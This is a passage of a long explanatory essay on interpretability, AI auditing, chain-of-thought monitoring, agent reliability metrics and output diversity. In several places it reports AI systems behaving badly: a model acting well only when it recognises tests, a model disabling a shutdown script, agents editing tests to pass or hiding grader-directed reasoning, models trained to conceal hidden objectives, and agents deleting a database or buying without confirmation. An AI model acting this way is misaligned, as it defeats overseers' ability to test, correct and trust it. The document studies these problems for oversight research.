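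More testing of the usual kind would not have exposed the asthma problem. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients in the records died, but that 20% would have died if doctors had sent them home. A model that gives these patients a 5% risk matches the records perfectly. Testing it on ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would only produce more good scores, and a corrected model would score worse. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and the model predicts this correctly.

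A different sort of test could have found the flaw. Sending a random half of asthma patients home would have revealed it, but would have put those patients in unacceptable danger. A safer test is to run the model on two copies of one patient's record, identical except that only one mentions asthma, and compare the results. This works on a neural network as well as on a readable model, but someone has to think of asthma first. A thorough tester could instead change each of the 46 inputs in turn, and the results would give her a rough global explanation of the model.

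Readability also has limits. The same paper describes a second model, which used 3,956 facts about each patient to predict whether they would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six that contributed most to risk for each of three patients. A graph also doesn't show which patterns are mistakes, so an expert who deletes every surprising pattern will delete some true ones. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the patterns for lung disease and chest pain had the same problem as the one for asthma, but they wanted to investigate further before editing the model.

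The project's caution may also have had a serious drawback. A drop in AUC from 0.86 to 0.77 means ranking many more patients wrongly, and nobody established whether the networks had the other dangerous flaws the researchers feared.

### The X-ray models

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, dozens of studies presented models for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that many of these models had learned to recognise something other than the disease. Because Covid-19 was new, researchers had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a network could score well by recognising the source. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues built a model typical of the published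 ones, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions.

The university's Allen School (2021) reports that the models did well on new images from the original sources, but that their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The researchers then used heat maps and image-generating networks to see which features mattered. They found that the models relied on features such as the text markers on an X-ray and the patient's position, as well as, or instead of, the lungs.

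In this case, better testing, with images from a second hospital system, showed that the models were unfit for use before anyone had looked at a heat map. A hospital deciding whether to buy one would have needed no other evidence. The researchers learned from the explanations what had gone wrong. This didn't give them a way to fix the models because, as Janizek points out, the known methods for weakening a misleading association fail when the association is perfect. It did help them decide what kind of data to look for next. They had expected images from a single region to be safer, but models trained on those images lost accuracy elsewhere too.

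The explanations themselves needed something like a test. Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well to someone who looks at a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many, so an auditor who checked five heat maps could have approved these models.

In the X-ray case, data from elsewhere showed that the models were wrong. But in the pneumonia case, other hospitals would probably have treated asthma patients the same way, so their records would have contained the same pattern. Seeing inside a model helps overseers most when no available test would reveal its mistake.

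### The dispute over large models

Each input to the pneumonia model had a graph that a doctor could read. A large language model has billions of weights and no such graphs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what it has learned by identifying which parts of the network respond to which concepts, and how those parts interact.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that interpretability research has become urgent. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because engineers set the conditions but don't design the structure that results. He says they therefore can't predict all of a model's harmful behaviour or rule it out. Questioning the model is of limited help when the worry is dishonesty, and he likens it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

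Amodei thought recent progress made success realistic. One method, the sparse autoencoder, separates a network's internal activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to a concept a person might recognise. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Its researchers had also traced some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei expected an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems in advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

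Although he was one of the strongest advocates of interpretability, he did not want governments to require such scans at that stage. He wrote that the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including any use of interpretability.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody forecasts the weather by tracking molecules. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the behavior of an advanced model, which fills terabytes, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one. A summary short enough to understand also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

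They support this with several disappointing results. One kind of heat map barely changed when researchers replaced parts of a trained network with random values, so the maps can't have been showing what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when researchers tried a second dataset, they found it responding to another kind. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but these parts explained less of its behavior when the format of the task changed slightly.

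The size of these models is a convincing reason not to expect a complete explanation. But overseers usually have a narrower question, and the answer can be short even when the model is huge. The most useful thing to know about the pneumonia model was that asthma lowered predicted risk, even though that leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend looking inside models, using representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They disagree with Amodei mostly about the level of detail at which to look.

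In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a position between the two. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, measures progress on concrete tasks, and tries the simplest method first.

The team's longer statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, criticizes the team's earlier work on sparse autoencoders for going too long without such checks. The researchers had measured how accurately the features reconstructed a network's activity, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. When they tried the features on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but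 it mostly didn't. They still think the method is good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

The overseers' main example of success comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, an unexpected improvement. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This supports the overseers' argument better than the medical cases do, because the behavioural tests had stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. Subtracting the direction only partly fixed the problem, so 8% may be too low. The method was simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

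The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against the pragmatic approach on the grounds that researchers who have to beat methods that ignore a model's insides will keep whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The DeepMind team concedes that research driven by curiosity alone may produce the biggest discoveries, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But an overseer who has to approve or reject a model this year mainly needs to know how interpretability methods compare with simpler ones.

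### What interpretability has added to audits

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic arranged such a comparison in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as exploiting biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, if it had learned that these programs favoured recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate where nobody wanted any.

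Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. Some of the successful teams made good use of sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases. The result is therefore clearer evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability. This matters for outside regulators and insurers, who often have no more access than the fourth team.

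Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

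The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone. The best tools raised this to as much as 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied prompts and returning all the responses, without looking inside the model being investigated. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of versions, which had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it and had received the milder training against admitting it. They made little difference on versions that had learned from example conversations. One interpretability tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

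These figures depend on who is using the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools surfaced useful evidence that the agent ignored, failed to separate from noise, or couldn't turn into a guess. Human experts, or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, might get more out of them. The planted behaviours also appear in conversation when someone asks the right question, which favours tools that ask many questions. Even so, the benchmark gives an auditor no reason to begin with interpretability.

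Developers have also begun using interpretability to explain behaviour they have already seen. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document that reports safety tests, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive. Someone who watched the model delete something it shouldn't have could not tell whether it had misjudged the situation or had represented the action as forbidden and gone ahead. These two problems need different remedies. The evidence is less direct than the word "aware" suggests, since researchers have to interpret patterns of internal activity, and here they worked for the company that made the model.

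### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can read them. The DeepMind team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an experiment, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model had a set of mathematics problems to finish and had been told that the shutdown would come before the end. Examining its internals would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers read its reasoning first. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. They added a sentence stating that the shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time.

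Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research institutes, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should consider preserving the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. They point out that a transformer performs a limited number of steps in sequence for each word it produces. On a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation. On easier problems the text may be optional.

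Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how much an overseer can learn from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. In effect, they want readability to be a default, but they don't propose a ban on unreadable reasoning.

The value of explainability as a default depends on whether a model's explanations faithfully reflect how it reached its answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. An overseer who relied on the models' stated reasoning would usually have missed the hint.

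Copying a hint takes almost no computation, however, so the models did not need to write anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in August 2025 with hints that took several steps to decipher. The written reasoning nearly always showed the model working out the hint. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument and suggests that written reasoning is most informative for long and difficult tasks.

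The evidence for newer models is mixed. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions occasional cases in which the model's internal activity concerned how a grader would score its work, but its written reasoning did not refer to a grader. Overseers can therefore investigate worrying reasoning, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini, but they can't conclude from innocent-looking reasoning that nothing is wrong.

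Keeping reasoning readable also has drawbacks, including smaller gains in accuracy. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. When they trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, people could check them more easily too, but accuracy rose only about half as much as with training for right answers alone. The study covered solutions meant for a reader, so the figure may not carry over to the private reasoning of later models.

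Written reasoning can also take more computation. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues let GPT-2, a small model from 2019, feed its internal state back into itself instead of turning each step into words. On school mathematics, it got 34.1% of answers right in about 8 steps, compared with 42.9% in 25 steps of written reasoning. On logic puzzles that required searching among many paths, it got 97.0% right in 14 steps, compared with 77.5% in 49 steps of written reasoning. If larger models show the same advantage from unwritten reasoning on valuable tasks, developers who insist on written reasoning will have to give up some speed, and perhaps some accuracy.

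*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a later OpenAI study by Melody Guan and colleagues, found that most of the leading models tested were fairly easy to monitor through their reasoning, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning generally revealed more. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, keep about the same ability, and give overseers more to read. The tradeoff is that the smaller model would need more total computation every time someone used it.

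## Which parts of dependability a system needs

Overseers who can't fully interpret a model still have to decide how dependable it must be before anyone uses it. They have to decide this separately for each part of dependability, because a system can have one part without the others. A bank wants the same application to get the same score every time. A novelist who asks a chatbot for plot ideas wants different ones each time, but she still doesn't want it to delete her manuscript.

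### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions, which come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds, as well as answering questions. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for all four dimensions together, whereas Avižienis and colleagues used it for one attribute of dependability.

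| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | success or failure; types of action; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | failing tools; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence indicate when it will fail? | calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
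| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | how often it breaks a rule; how serious the breaches are |

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. So an agent that solves 20% of tasks both normally and when its tools keep failing gets a perfect score.

Predictability requires both calibration and discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the tasks it got wrong. The measure of discrimination is AUC, the same statistic as in the pneumonia project, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success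 counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the OpenAI model solved 79.5% of airline customer service tasks. Its discrimination was 0.72 and its Brier score was 0.84. An agent that reported 79.5% confidence every time would also have scored 0.84, so by that measure GPT-5.5's confidence added almost no information beyond its average success rate.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks rules and the average severity of the violations. A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, such as charging the right amount or checking a customer's identity. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1 even though it broke a rule in about one task in 16. Rabanser and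 colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. If it solves the task with probability p, its score is

(2p − 1)²

At p = 0.9, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Two attempts at such a task would agree 82% of the time, because both succeed 81% of the time and both fail 1%. The formula rescales this agreement so that a coin toss scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. An earlier version gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after readers pointed this out.

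The score is also 0.64 at p = 0.1, and an agent that never solves a task scores a perfect 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents listed on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, solves 16.7% of its tasks, yet only four agents have higher outcome consistency.

The score is most informative when it compares agents of similar accuracy. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and scores 1, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task and scores 0.04. A company could give agent A only the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff. It could not do this with agent B, which could fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar comparison in reply to the objection that capable models will automatically be reliable. They accept that a model that was always right would be perfectly consistent,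 but point out that current models are far from that accurate.

### Fifteen models, and some newer ones

The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web research and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped another 24 airline tasks in which others had found errors. They also closed loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers in their input files or online.

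Each agent attempted every task five times. This slightly overestimates consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success has a true consistency score of 0.64, but its scores over many five-attempt tests would average 0.71. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, and on GAIA hardly at all. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the same request was reworded. Calibration and rule-following improved, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

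Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the scoring method. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Twelve of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, so improvements there can raise the average only slightly. An agent that went from solving a task 10% of the time to 90% would gain nothing in outcome consistency, though customers would call it more reliable. The inconsistency of recent models is therefore a more convincing finding than the nearly flat trend.

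In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still listed the same 15 agents, so it did not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or anything newer. Other researchers have measured how often some of these models repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) used 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) used 100 programming tasks chosen to be hard for current models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests auditing, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes 50 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop.

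| Test and attempts per task | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | Success on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues, 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% | 47% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues, 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% | 36% |
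| *cua-speedrun*, 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.2% | 84% | 88% |

The figures for repeated attempts aren't comparable between tests, since 20 successes in a row are harder than five. They can also make a model look more erratic than it is. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the business test, succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Instead, about 71% of its successes came from tasks it solved every time.

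Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. In five runs of each desktop task, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.97. It was far less consistent at auditing. A company therefore has to measure consistency on its own tasks and run each one more than once. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them were passed every time, and a single run could not show which 12. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that the evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

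### Variation that does no harm

In the desktop test, GPT-6 Astra correctly cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five attempts. One attempt took 97 seconds because the agent entered formulas one row at a time, while another took 40 seconds because it filled the whole column at once. This variation would lower the agent's score on a metric that rewards identical sequences of actions.

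Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistent sequences of actions are valuable when auditors have to reproduce what an agent did, but may be "less desirable in open-ended creative workflows", where users of the framework can leave that metric out. In an appendix, they consider the broader objection that the dimensions are not always desirable. They accept that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but bad at its job. They reply that people can weight each dimension to suit their purpose, exclude some, or use the scores only for diagnosis.

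That reply makes dependability a set of options instead of a single default, which is much of what critics from art and design want. But the brainstorming example is a weaker objection to consistency than it seems, because outcome consistency depends on whether each attempt succeeds, and successful attempts can produce different text. If success meant useful ideas, a tool that offered ten new and useful ideas every morning would get a perfect score. Most creative users want varied output from a tool that works every day. The measure is harder to apply to artists who use errors as material, because they may not have decided in advance what counts as success.

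### Dependable systems from undependable parts

A system can be dependable even if some of its parts are not. Suppose each answer from a generator has a 10% chance of being right, and a checker always tells right answers from wrong ones. The chance that 40 independent tries all fail is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the system finds a right answer in about 98.5% of runs.

Now suppose the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are right, it passes all 100 and nine of the 900 wrong ones, so about 92% of the answers it accepts are right. Allowing more tries won't raise that figure, and harder tasks lower it. If only 1% of candidates are right, the checker passes nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

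*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes a real system of this kind, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. A language model writes short programs meant to construct a mathematical object. An evaluator runs each program and scores the result, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on.

One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. (Lines can wrap round the edges of the grid.) FunSearch found 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer can verify the answer by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point wasn't chosen. That check is as conclusive as a machine-checked proof, no matter how many bad programs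 the language model wrote during the search.

Few tasks have such a good checker. Programmers use automated tests, but an agent may be able to tamper with them. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that some runs lost credit because the agent edited the project's own tests to make them pass.

A second copy of the same model may also be a poor checker. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both, but 10% do if they miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on one model tend to fail together, so engineers can't multiply their failure rates. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that comparing several answers from one model has a similar weakness, because an error the model makes consistently can escape detection.

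Retrying a task helps only if the results vary between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its programming runs. If it had that chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 79% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved 47%. On desktop tasks, four extra attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by less than one percentage point, because it nearly always got the same result on each attempt at a task. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 suits users who can check several attempts, since it solved more programming tasks at least once, and that GPT-6 Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right, since it solved more of them on every attempt.

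### The price of declining to answer

A system can avoid many errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, but it will also withhold some right answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of 60 easy questions right and 40% of 40 hard ones. If it declines all the hard questions, it avoids 24 errors but withholds 16 right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty for errors | Score with one point off per error |
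|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | 46 |
| Declines hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 |

A system that declines the hard questions avoids 24 errors but also withholds 16 right answers. That tradeoff is worth making for medicine doses but not for a pub quiz.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess rather than admit they don't know. These benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few tests for made-up answers would leave this incentive in place. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance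 of being right was above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold would be 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also gives a statistical reason to expect errors from the initial stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from patterns in the data. The paper still argues that such errors are avoidable, because a model can abstain.

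A model may guess even when told not to. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. In the older vocabulary of dependability, this makes the system safer but less available. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about doses would never recommend a dangerous dose, but it would not help a parent who asked for one.

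### Robustness against accuracy

Making a model robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose one input indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many other inputs are each only weakly related to the answer. Combined, they indicate the right answer almost every time, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. A model that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Any model that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under one.

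Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a model could in principle be both accurate and robust on common image datasets, because images from different categories are far enough apart. They blamed training methods for the trade-off. On a standard set of small images, the best models get almost every image right without an attack, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 74% accuracy under attack. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise this figure slowly, to a ceiling of about 90%.

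Rabanser and colleagues' results show no obvious trade-off between accuracy and robustness to everyday changes, such as reworded requests and failing tools. The three most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker solve 79% to 80% of tasks and have robustness scores between 0.94 and 0.97. A company worried about ordinary disruptions may therefore be able to have both. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so a company that expects attackers has less reason to assume this.

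### Incidents and autonomy

Undependable agents have already caused harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention a programming assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation.

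These incidents call for different remedies. At Replit, a single forbidden action did the damage, and good average scores for consistency or robustness would not have undone it. The Air Canada chatbot could have been consistent while giving every customer the same wrong answer, so checking its answers against the airline's published policy would have helped more than improving its consistency. The incidents also don't show how common such failures are, because nobody recorded how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

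Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent coding assistant is only a nuisance if a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, every mistake reaches a customer. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

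The rule depends on human reviewers catching mistakes, but people often accept a system's bad advice. Deloitte's staff could have looked up every reference before delivering the report, but the errors still got through. Agents' mistakes can be even harder to spot. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a reviewer who read only the final message could easily miss the failure.

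Autonomy is also a poor guide to the dependability a system needs unless we consider the harm it could do. *Learning to See* runs all day without anyone approving its images, and a bad image hurts nobody. A program that only suggests drug doses never acts by itself, but a doctor who overlooks one error could kill a patient. Companies can limit the harm without improving an agent. If an agent can edit only a copy of a database, and a person compares the copy with the original before replacing the original, the agent can fail quite often without destroying anything.

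## Whether training for dependable output reduces variety

A chatbot could in principle be dependable and still offer a novelist a variety of plots. In practice, developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, and after this training the models' answers are more alike. The complaint that dependability narrows what a system can offer is easiest to test in this form, because researchers can measure the loss of variety.

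Suppose a chatbot has ten equally good plots for a ghost story and is equally likely to give any of them. Two users who each ask for one will get the same plot 10% of the time. If training raises the probability of one plot to 90% and the other nine share the rest, the two users will match about 81% of the time, almost always because both get the favourite (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Each user may be happy with the plot, but users who ask several times lose out, as do readers who keep meeting the same story.

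### How ratings concentrate the answers

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its answers are erratic but varied. Developers then commonly train it further in four steps.

1. They train it to imitate example answers, which people or other models have written. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
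3. A reward model learns to predict these choices and gives any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

If the last step maximised the average score and nothing else, the model would have no reason to keep any answer except the highest-scoring one. The penalty works against this. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

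new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Small differences in score can still have large effects. If β is 0.1, a plot that scores 0.4 points more than nine equally likely rivals becomes about 55 times as likely as each of them, and users get it 86% of the time. Raters might have been almost as pleased with the others.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters make this worse because they like familiar text. They treat the score as the answer's real quality plus a bonus for being typical, which equals α times the logarithm of the old probability. Putting this into the formula gives

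new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If raters don't prefer typical answers, α is 0, and equally good answers keep their old proportions. When α is above 0, training makes the answers the base model already gave most often even more common. Suppose all ten plots are equally good, but the base model gives one of them 18% of the time and each of the others 9%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the most common plot's share rises to 88%.

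To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a sound judgement of quality.

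### Base models and their trained versions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early, careful comparison of a model after supervised fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which covers steps 2 to 4). Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF the summaries were better, including on news articles unlike anything in the training data, but they were much more alike in wording and meaning. How often they contradicted one another did not change noticeably.

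Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety when models followed general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They also tried a stronger penalty, which should preserve more variety according to the formula, but variety fell further. Real training doesn't reach the formula's ideal result, so the formula explains a pressure towards similar answers but doesn't predict how similar they will be.

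*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four trained versions of it. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base model's numbers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight excess of 7s. The trained versions gave 7 far more often, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the trained versions usually avoided repeating any, whereas truly random sequences of that length most often contain three repeats.

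The models also played hide and seek against a program that knew how likely they were to choose each hiding place. A player who chose completely at random would win about 85% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, and the trained versions won between 31% and 53%. These tasks require variety, so the trained models were less dependable at them as well as less varied.

Readers compared four-line poems by the base model and two trained versions on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the one judged most pleasant. It wrote the readers' favourite on one topic, and its typical poem ranked tenth or eleventh out of 15 for preference. Readers tended to prefer the poems they found more pleasant, and their preferences had almost no relation to originality. The result is tentative because it covers only four topics, but it shows how training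 on preferences could discourage originality even when readers recognise it.

### The same answers from different models

The novelist could try several chatbots, but this helps only if they give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. They measured similarity by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

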